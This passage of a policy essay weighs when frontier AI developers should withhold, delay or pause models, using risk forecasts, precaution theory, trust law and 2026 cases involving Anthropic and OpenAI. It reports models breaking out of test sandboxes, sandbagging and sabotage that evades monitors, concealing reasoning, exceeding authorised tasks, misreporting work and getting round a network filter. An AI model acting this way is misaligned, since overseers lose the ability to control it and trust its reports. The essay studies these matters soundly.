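| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Panel of Saeri and colleagues, for dangerous AI capabilities | A million deaths, $100 billion lost, or similar | 2030 | 21.5% |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent disempowerment | Not stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
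| Forecasting tournaments | Roughly 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |

The 2023 survey figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares them with answers from an audience at Harvard. Half of the 1,321 researchers who answered that question put the risk at 5% or less, and a minority with much higher estimates raised the mean. The Harvard audience averaged 50.5% before the event. The wording differed slightly, but much of the gap is probably because the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject.

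Saeri and colleagues raise the same worry about their own panel. Many experts had volunteered, and each rated only the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones that worry them most. Subject experts also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The figures from forecasting tournaments are much lower, but they also describe a far worse event. The 18 risks can't be added together, because one disaster could fall under several of them.

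Someone who trusts the lowest forecast may still have a duty to act. A 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths, valued at $10 million each, is an expected loss of $800 billion, so a delay costing $10 billion would pay for itself if it removed one-eightieth of that risk. Nobody can show whether a three-month delay would remove an eightieth of the risk, half of it, or none, and for a sceptic this is a stronger objection than the low probability.

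### What counts as knowing

Hansson describes someone who finds an old revolver, checks it carefully and concludes that it is empty. He can fairly say he knows this. If somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can just as reasonably refuse. The evidence hasn't changed, but being wrong would now kill him. Hansson similarly distinguishes science, where anyone who claims a new effect has to prove it, from safety decisions, where ignoring every sign of danger that falls short of proof would be hard to defend.

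A developer can know enough to act before it knows enough to publish a scientific result. How much evidence it needs to act depends partly on where the evidence comes from.

Test results are the strongest evidence when they reveal a dangerous capability. If testers find that a model gives novices usable help with a dangerous virus, others can repeat the test, and the developer doesn't need an agreed probability of an epidemic before it blocks that help. A test that finds no danger is weaker evidence. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests covers everything users will try, and that a capable model might deliberately underperform. A developer that finds nothing therefore can't conclude that there is no danger.

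A case is harder to judge when most of a company's safety team thinks a model is too risky but no test has crossed a threshold. The team has seen more than anyone outside and may have noticed things the tests weren't designed to measure. But its members also talk to one another every day, and people who worry about AI are more likely to take such jobs. A general estimate like Hubinger's doesn't identify which model is dangerous. If most of the plumbers a trustee hired distrusted a boiler that had passed inspection, she would be unwise to run it until she knew why. The developer should likewise hold off until it has the team's reasons in writing and has answered them.

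In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his earlier employer, of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence. His resignation shows how one informed person saw the industry, but it isn't a finding about a particular model. Companies with thousands of staff will nearly always employ someone who is alarmed, so one employee's alarm can't oblige a company to stop, though it can oblige it to investigate, as a trustee would have to. If a researcher describes a specific way a model could cause a disaster, and checking it would take a week, releasing the model before the check is done is hard to excuse.

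### Tiny probabilities and false alarms

If a large enough disaster can justify acting on a small probability, it may seem to justify acting on any probability. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, which is a lot for one product. Counting the people who might live in future, which one conservative estimate puts at 10¹⁶, raises the expected loss to 10 billion. On the more extravagant estimates, even a chance of one in 10³⁰ looks intolerable, and nobody could cross a street, because doing so might start a chain of events that ended in a world war.

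Häggström doesn't think arithmetic of this kind can settle the matter, and he leaves future generations out of his case against the AI companies. The precautionary tradition offers a different answer. The philosopher David Resnik limits precaution to reasonable measures against plausible threats, which requires scientific arguments for the threat beyond the fact that nobody can rule it out. The threat from a model that can already help with part of a weapon easily meets that requirement, but the threat of a spreadsheet program destroying the world doesn't. The difficult cases lie in between, such as a loss of control to a model much more capable than any that exists. Even for that threat, the lowest forecast in the table is 1 in 10,000, which is about the highest risk of death that Hansson found anyone proposing to ignore.

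False alarms are the other worry. In *Thompson*, the judges feared that constant warnings about released offenders would lead people to ignore the warnings. A developer that delayed a release whenever someone was anxious would waste a lot of money and keep useful products from people who need them. On the figures in the illustration, though, a thousand delays cost as much as one catastrophe, so a developer could be wrong 999 times for each time it was right and still break even. The *Thompson* problem is also worse for disclosure than for restraint, because a needless public warning takes attention from everyone who hears it, while a needless delay mainly harms the developer and its customers.

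The philosopher Daniel Steel reviewed cases that critics had cited as excessive precaution. Often no regulation had followed, and where it had, it was mostly limited, cheap and fairly easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. Delays in responding to real dangers, by contrast, had repeatedly led to serious and lasting harm, so he concludes that the usual bias is towards acting too late. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because needlessly delaying a frontier model might let a less careful competitor take the lead, a risk that a needless warning label on a sweetener doesn't carry.

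## Holding back a model from release

A developer worried about a model can delay its release. It can also keep the model off the market permanently, give it to a few chosen organisations, or sell it to everybody with its most dangerous abilities blocked. OpenAI and Anthropic tried all of these in 2026.

A released model can do harm because people misuse it, or because it does something harmful that nobody asked for, such as breaking into a computer while trying to finish an ordinary task. Each form of restraint reduces only part of this risk.

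| Form of restraint | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Misuse by customers, and harm the model might do while working for them | Staff use, theft of the weights, escapes during testing |
| Release to a small group | Most misuse by strangers | Misuse or leaks by the group, and the model's mistakes on their systems |
| Release with dangerous abilities blocked | Misuse by people who can't get past the blocks | Skilled attackers who can, and harm that nobody asked for |
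| Delayed release | Whatever the developer or others fix in the meantime | Everything they don't fix |

To block an ability, a developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and adds classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and stop the ones that look dangerous. The model still has the ability, so anyone who gets past the blocks can use it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, though the classifiers might have caught some of those.

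Blocking customers' requests also does little about a model that oversteps its limits while doing permitted work. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated test environment, on tasks that mostly couldn't be solved without escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also more often identified its situation as a possible test, so the 3.1% figure may understate the problem.

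### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. Without human help, the model could find flaws that the makers of major operating systems and web browsers didn't know about, and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company gave the model only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cyber defence. The aim was for them to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

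Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview under its safety framework, but it chose to hold the model back. The company judged the overall catastrophic risk to be low, and thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

Anthropic withheld the model but published a 244-page system card, the company's first for a model it wasn't selling generally, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In the card, Anthropic reported rare cases of its models doing things they were clearly forbidden to do, and even rarer ones in which they seemed to hide it. Anthropic also admitted that it had found mistakes late in its evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model, and that it might not have found them all.

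The public got a similar model about two months later. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hacking tasks blocked, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). The US government limited access to Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 that month. It lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic improved the blocks, and a smaller group than before later regained access to Mythos 5, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

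Anthropic has kept this arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes one model with two levels of safeguards, Fable for everyone and Mythos for approved users. In November the company released version 5.2 the same way and opened Mythos to more firms in the United States and abroad.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached that level. In tests the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. OpenAI was following its already published framework, which requires stronger safeguards at this level.

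OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. A limited group of organisations got the model first, and in *GPT-6 Astra* OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days. OpenAI restricted advanced cybersecurity work for longer. It offered that work at first to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to approved defenders.

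On the day of release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected.

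OpenAI released Astra anyway. It argued that these results came mostly from tests in which people had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke security rules less often overall than its predecessor. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools.

In one of OpenAI's own tests, built after the summer's break-ins, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems when it was stuck on a hard task. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute tested it without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. The result therefore doesn't show how often customers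 would see such behaviour, but it does show that OpenAI's finding of no attacks depended on the test.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe.

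The fault came partly from an improvement. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model was better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. A model that persists when it meets obstacles will sometimes bypass restrictions that people set on purpose.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra completely, but Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would look for the cause of the deceptive behaviour, train the correct behaviour, and use the same base model for later versions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1.

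OpenAI was frank in its system card for GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It found that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. GPT-6.2 was also better at evading monitoring in some tests.

Leaving out obstacles resembles one of the faults that kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1. The fault may be much milder in GPT-6.2, and OpenAI may have fixed the worse problem of exceeding authority. But Jain described GPT-6.1's faults in words, and the press accounts give no scores. Without scores, an outsider can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met OpenAI's standard for release or OpenAI lowered that standard.

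### Telling without holding back, and holding back without telling

Suppose the trustee with the gas boiler turns it off and tells the sisters only that it "wasn't quite right". She has explained too little, but her choice is much easier to defend than sending them a full report and leaving the boiler on, because she can send the report later.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 and gave a short explanation. Its release of GPT-6 Astra came closer to disclosing a risk without acting on it, but only for the finding about monitoring, since OpenAI had restricted the model's hacking abilities and added safeguards. Whether a trustee could defend that release depends on how dangerous the model was, not on whether OpenAI published the finding.

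Developers judge a model's behaviour partly by monitoring it, so evidence of good behaviour is worth less when the model is better at hiding bad behaviour. This weakens the argument for releasing Astra, which was that a better-behaved model is safer even if it is harder to monitor. That argument could still be right, but a trustee who released Astra would need some evidence that didn't depend on the monitors, such as the results of outside testers who had tried hard to catch it misbehaving.

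Holding back a model without explaining why has drawbacks too. Another developer may be training a model with the same fault and could learn from the test results. Outsiders can't tell whether the company is being careful or hiding an embarrassing defect. An attacker probably wouldn't benefit from knowing how often GPT-6.1 misreported its work, so OpenAI could have published those scores alongside GPT-6.2's.

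Anthropic both restricted Mythos Preview and published long, often unflattering findings about it. Of the three decisions, this is the easiest for a trustee to defend, at least with respect to the public. Anthropic's own staff had already been using the model for weeks.

### Dangers that come before release

Keeping a model from customers would not have prevented the break-ins that the two companies disclosed in 2026, because they happened during testing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the most serious one a week after it happened, and that one of the models involved was unreleased. OpenAI has since deactivated that model.

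Staff use is a separate danger. A developer's engineers use its newest models to write code, run experiments and produce training data. A model that misbehaves during this work could damage the company's systems or interfere with the training of its successors. Anyone who stole the model would also get a version without the public safeguards.

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview widely available to its staff on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of the model. Before doing so, it held a 24-hour review, the first of its kind at the company, to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. The review was an improvement, but a day is very short for judging a model the company later considered too dangerous to sell. Anthropic's card for the model describes a few troubling actions by early internal versions, and problems in the company's safety processes that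 it found only after using the model internally.

OpenAI tightened its rules during the year. For GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an alignment test that a model had to pass before staff could use it, and stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model did. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with its "High" rating for self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. Before widening its use inside the company, OpenAI built a central system, Control Room, that watches the models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

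Outsiders have little chance to check any of this. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose what developers should reveal. They cover any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining the training systems, whether or not the public can use it too. Their questions concern what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply, and who oversees them. They give priority to four that should cost a company little to answer:

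1. Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees one?
2. How far are its internal models ahead of its public ones in important areas?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues concede that publishing too much could help attackers, reveal trade secrets or encourage rivals to speed up, so they would keep the details confidential.

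They also acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify a report without access to the models. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later, but that seems optimistic when the record might never be checked. Direct access works better. A researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, and four large developers have since let METR assess their most capable internal models.

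Even a perfect report would only be disclosure. The first question, about what a company will do if it finds a worrying behaviour, comes closest to requiring more, since the company can be held to its published answer. But a developer could answer that it would investigate and carry on, and still have reported everything it was asked for. A trustee who stopped renting out flats above an unsafe boiler, but kept the boiler running to heat her own office, would still be endangering the neighbours. Similarly, a developer that won't sell a model but lets thousands of staff use it needs to show that its internal safeguards are adequate for the danger. If they aren't, it has to restrict its own use as well.

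### What restraint costs

Customers lost little when GPT-6.1 was held back for seven weeks, because they could still use GPT-6 Astra. Restrictions on hacking abilities do more harm, because the people who protect software need the same skills as the people who attack it.

Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, says Mythos 5.2 found flaws at roughly twice the rate of Mythos 5.1 in Mozilla's scans. Anthropic also cites an unnamed security firm, which found that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos discovered were missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. These are launch endorsements, but if they are even roughly right, security teams without access are missing bugs they could have fixed.

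Some of that benefit reaches people who never use the model. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who updates the browser is safer. A small group can therefore do much of the defensive work if it includes the people who maintain widely used software. Such a group helps much less with a program that one hospital wrote for itself, or with old software that nobody maintains.

Blocks also stop harmless work. OpenAI has acknowledged that the stricter limits on GPT-6.2 restrict some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security tasks. Fable's classifiers block most biology research, and users get an answer from a weaker model instead. Anthropic reported about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and claimed that the safeguards were just as strong. If so, many of the earlier blocks protected nobody. A developer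 that blocks too much at first can loosen the limits later, as Anthropic did, but it can't undo a successful attack on a hospital.

The developer also has to choose who gets access, and it could favour the customers who pay most or firms whose goodwill it wants. A trustee's duty of impartiality would require the developer to choose organisations by how much good they could do with the model and how safely they would use it. Anthropic's first choice of partners, organisations that maintain important software, fits that test fairly well. Volunteers who maintain widely used free software would also qualify, but a developer could easily pass them over for a bank.

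### Not selling an unsafe product

A much simpler view, which avoids most of this, is that a developer shouldn't sell an unsafe model, just as a shop shouldn't sell a toaster that gives people electric shocks.

The simple view accounts well for the GPT-6.1 case. OpenAI had a standard for how its models should behave, found that GPT-6.1 fell short, and didn't sell it. The simple view can also allow for limited release, since a product may be safe for some customers and not for others. Chemical suppliers, for example, sell laboratories substances that they wouldn't sell to a teenager.

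The rule against selling unsafe products works less well when nobody knows whether the product is safe. An engineer can test a toaster against an agreed standard, and the toaster won't behave differently during the test. GPT-6.2 Astra and the new Claude models both showed more signs than their predecessors of recognising a test, so good results are weaker evidence of safety than they used to be. If "unsafe" means proven dangerous, the rule would let a developer sell nearly anything it hadn't examined closely. If it means not proven safe, the rule would probably forbid every frontier model, including ones that have been on sale for years without a disaster.

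A sensible duty to hold back a model would require more evidence of safety as the possible harm grows. It would not leave the developer to judge that evidence alone, because the developer makes money if the model is released. The UK AI Security Institute and METR both tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 before release. Outside testers can't remove the uncertainty, but they have less reason than the developer to explain away a bad result.

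Releasing a model in stages can supply some of the missing evidence, since a small group of customers will use it in ways that testers didn't think of. A developer can learn a lot from this about faults that show up early and do limited damage, such as misreported work, but it can't safely learn about a fault whose first sign would be a catastrophe.

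## Slowing or pausing development while rivals continue

A developer may have to slow model development if it fears a fault that would go unnoticed until it caused a catastrophe. This hurts the developer more than withholding a finished product, because competitors keep training while it waits. Many companies have promised to stop if necessary, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training for a while. How much more they owe the public depends partly on what their rivals would do.

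### Promises to stop

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below them. The commitments contained no exception for a company whose competitors kept developing, but each company set its own thresholds and nobody could enforce the promise.

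Anthropic had made a more detailed promise in September 2023, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models by danger into levels loosely based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle germs. The company would pause if it became able to train a more dangerous model before it could meet the safety requirements for that model's level. The policy allowed loosening this rule only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless work was about to cause a global catastrophe.

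A new version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping training wouldn't have helped anyone. OpenAI had adopted a similar exception in April 2025. Its framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it must first announce the change and judge that it won't meaningfully raise the overall risk.

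Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that Anthropic's revision showed that methods of assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with what models could do. Anthropic had written its 2023 pledge for that situation. The new condition also releases the company from the pledge when the race is close, which is when it will be most tempted to skimp on safety.

In Anthropic's favour, it changed the promise openly instead of quietly breaking it, and a trustee who finds she can't keep her word ought to say so early. California's act would have allowed the change. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a framework for the California act separate from its own policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another that it means.

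### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents, the first of which was the July break-in at Hugging Face. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. The pause covered the training that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

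On 20 September an agent in another training run got round a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run. Press Trust of India reported that the company then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, until it was confident it had added enough safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the pause can't have lasted much more than eight weeks.

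On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that he denied responding to any particular incident. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* adds that Anthropic had found and fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems, and that Amodei might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with the progress.

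A six-week delay is significant because, as Mint notes, only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Mint also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, the delay holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. Nobody outside the company can yet say how much safer it will make the model.

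Anthropic has also imposed a 14-day wait on itself before it uses a new model to help improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Amodei suggests that the law should make every company wait 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter as long as the one its CEO suggests for every company. If safety requires the longer wait, only the presence of rivals could excuse the shorter one.

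### The biologists' moratorium

Biologists once stopped a line of research before it had hurt anybody. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

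In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, to consider writing guidelines, and called for an international meeting. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and replaced the moratorium with rules that required stricter containment for more dangerous experiments and kept the most dangerous ones off limits. Berg later recalled that scientists everywhere had respected the moratorium.

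The moratorium held partly because the people with most to gain from breaking it had signed the letter, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, whose experiments had made the technique practical. Public grants paid for most of the work, so anyone who ignored the letter risked losing future grants. They also couldn't publish their results without revealing what they had done. The moratorium covered only some experiments, and everyone could expect it to end or change at a meeting seven months away. In the meantime, scientists could do other useful work, such as designing weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory.

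Commercial interest strained the later rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was competing to clone the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH hadn't yet approved. The team said it had destroyed the material, and it repeated the work with an approved carrier.

AI developers have been in that kind of race from the start. They keep their methods secret, and a developer that broke a moratorium would win customers, whereas a biologist who did so would have lost her standing. They also have no equivalent of the NIH, which funded the biologists' research and could attach conditions to the money. The biologists could pause two kinds of experiment and continue the rest, but the training that makes a general-purpose model better at medicine may also make it better at hacking.

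A pause in AI development would in one respect be easier to police than the 1974 pause. A biologist could have cheated with a few flasks, while training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre that is difficult to hide and that few companies can afford. The 1974 case therefore gives some hope for a short, narrow pause that all the leading companies join. It gives much less hope for a company stopping alone, since Berg's group asked everybody to stop at once.

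### "Somebody else will build it"

Companies usually defend carrying on with some version of the replacement argument, the claim that restraint achieves nothing because a rival will do the same thing anyway. Set out in full, it goes like this:

1. If this company stops, a rival will build an equally dangerous model at about the same time.
2. So the public will be in as much danger as before.
3. The only reason to stop would be to reduce that danger.
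4. So the company has no duty to stop.

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One example is a scientist who works on chemical weapons and says that somebody else would take the job if he didn't. In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl. The bandits then develop scruples, and on the next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can feel the difference any one bandit makes, but they all go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm, even when it is spread across all the villagers.

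That disposes of a company's excuse that it adds only a small part of the industry's total risk.

The replacement argument is harder to answer. If another bandit is waiting outside the village to replace anyone who stays at home, staying at home saves the villagers no beans, and Glover's point about shares doesn't settle what a bandit should do. Glover thought side effects often matter in such cases, including the example a refusal sets for others. He had less sympathy for refusing merely to keep one's own hands clean.

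The argument depends heavily on its first step, which is rarely quite true. A rival's model may arrive months later or be a little less dangerous, and a few months may be enough to fix something. Some dangers are also specific to one company. If thieves steal a model's weights from Anthropic because it trained the model before it could secure the weights, they gain something that OpenAI's existence didn't give them. A precaution against theft is therefore worth taking even if competitors continue, unless their models are just as easy to steal.

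Trust law rejects the third step, at least when the trustee profits. In *Keech v Sandford*, an English case from 1726, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took a new one for himself. The child lost nothing he could have had, and if the trustee had declined, the landlord would presumably have found another tenant. The court still made the trustee hand over the lease and the profits. The judge, Lord King, accepted that this made the trustee the only person who couldn't have the lease, but he expected that few leases would be renewed for children if trustees could profit from a refusal.

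A developer in a trustee's position couldn't justify keeping its profits just by saying that a rival would have earned them instead. The rule in *Keech* doesn't require the developer to stop work, but it suggests a way to test its sincerity. A company that continues only because stopping would be useless could give up the profit, for instance by spending it on safety research that competitors can use.

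### A sum for stopping

How much good a company does by stopping depends on four quantities. They are the risk it adds, the share of that risk that rivals wouldn't replace, the effect of its example on rivals and governments, and the influence it gives up:

reduction in risk = (risk added × share not replaced) + effect on others − influence lost

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's work adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. If the company stops, rivals replace 80% of that added risk, so stopping directly removes 0.2 points. Rivals also become more careful or a government acts in response, which removes another 0.1. But the company can no longer shape safety research, industry habits or legislation as a leading developer, and that adds back 0.2. The net reduction is 0.1 points, which in the earlier illustration of a catastrophe with a million deaths was just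 enough to justify a delay costing $10 billion.

| Assumptions (all figures in percentage points) | Risk not replaced | Effect on others | Influence lost | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Rivals replace everything | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| A shutdown moves governments to act | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Careless rivals take over and nobody else reacts | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
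| A short delay to secure the weights, which removes 0.1 points, 80% of it not replaced | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

In the starting case, stopping still breaks even if rivals replace 90% of the risk, so a company's restraint can be worthwhile even if rivals largely fill its place. The short delay does well because the company remains a competitor and keeps nearly all its influence. A permanent exit could turn out much better or much worse.

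Nobody can measure how slowing or pausing would affect others, or how much influence the company would lose. A company that wants to carry on has a strong incentive to give a high estimate of the influence it would lose, because that is an estimate of its own importance. Lange's order for conflicts of interest would at least require the company to let someone independent make the estimates.

### Would one company's exit move governments?

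*A frontier AI company should shut down*, an essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about AI, makes the boldest case for a large effect on others. It argues that any one of the leading companies should close and announce that it doesn't know how to make the technology safe. Governments have heard many warnings from companies that go on building, and would find it much harder to dismiss a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars that shut itself down. The closure would also show competitors that restraint was possible. The author doesn't expect it to produce good regulation by itself, but still thinks it a better bet than racing ahead while doing some safety research on the side.

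Closing a profitable company over AI risk would be the most forceful disclosure the company could make. Readers can discount a warning in a prospectus because issuing one takes little sacrifice, but they could not reasonably dismiss a shutdown as marketing, since the company would be giving up its profits.

Readers of the essay raised several objections. One imagined himself as a rival chief executive the day after a company closed, telling investors that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had shut itself down, and that his own company had a new technique to keep it safe. A liar would then be leading the race. Others expected the public to conclude that the company had been losing anyway. Shareholders might block a closure, the government might demand the model weights and computers, or competitors might hire the staff. When somebody asked whether a tobacco company had ever closed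 after people learned that smoking kills, the author knew of no comparable case.

Anthropic's founding idea is a reason to keep developing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it a "Race to the Top", in which a successful and careful company induces others to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. A company that had closed would have no new recruits and so could not influence rivals this way.

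Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Both concessions weaken the case against slowing down, because they imply that a company that slips to second place keeps some of its influence and takes some pressure off everyone else. Mowshowitz presses this point and adds that pulling rivals up to Anthropic's standard achieves little if that standard is "woefully inadequate".

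Some replies on LessWrong describe a middle course. A company could keep selling its existing models, stop training more powerful ones, and spend its effort on making the existing ones reliable and hard to misuse. It would keep its customers, much of its income and some influence on legislation. It would probably fall behind within a year or so and gradually lose that influence, but the rest of the world would have had a year to respond. A trustee who had lost confidence in the next model could defend this much more easily than either closing overnight or carrying on.

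### How far behind China would stay

American companies often name China as the rival that would replace them. In December 2026, a writer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, tried to estimate what would happen if American developers slowed down. Chinese models are now about six or seven months behind American ones. The writer thinks the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow American ones closely.

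The difference comes from what the writer calls drafting, a cycling term for riding in another racer's slipstream. One form is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. Chinese developers can also copy methods that American companies have already proved, buy training materials months later at a much lower price, or steal secrets.

The larger figure rests mainly on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months. The writer admits that the evidence for that estimate is scarce, but other estimates are broadly similar.

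In one of the two kinds of slowdown the writer considers, American companies accept limits on computing power or on the use of AI to automate research. They would lose a good part of their lead but probably not all of it. Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so if each doubling contributes equally, each accounts for a little over three months of the 13-month lead. By this rough estimate, American developers who halved their computing power would lose about a quarter of their lead.

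In the other kind of slowdown, companies keep building but wait longer to release finished models. Chinese developers would also wait longer for models to learn from, so the true gap between American and Chinese developers would probably hold and might even widen. If learning from American models gives Chinese developers six months of progress, an extra six-month delay in release would roughly cancel that gain.

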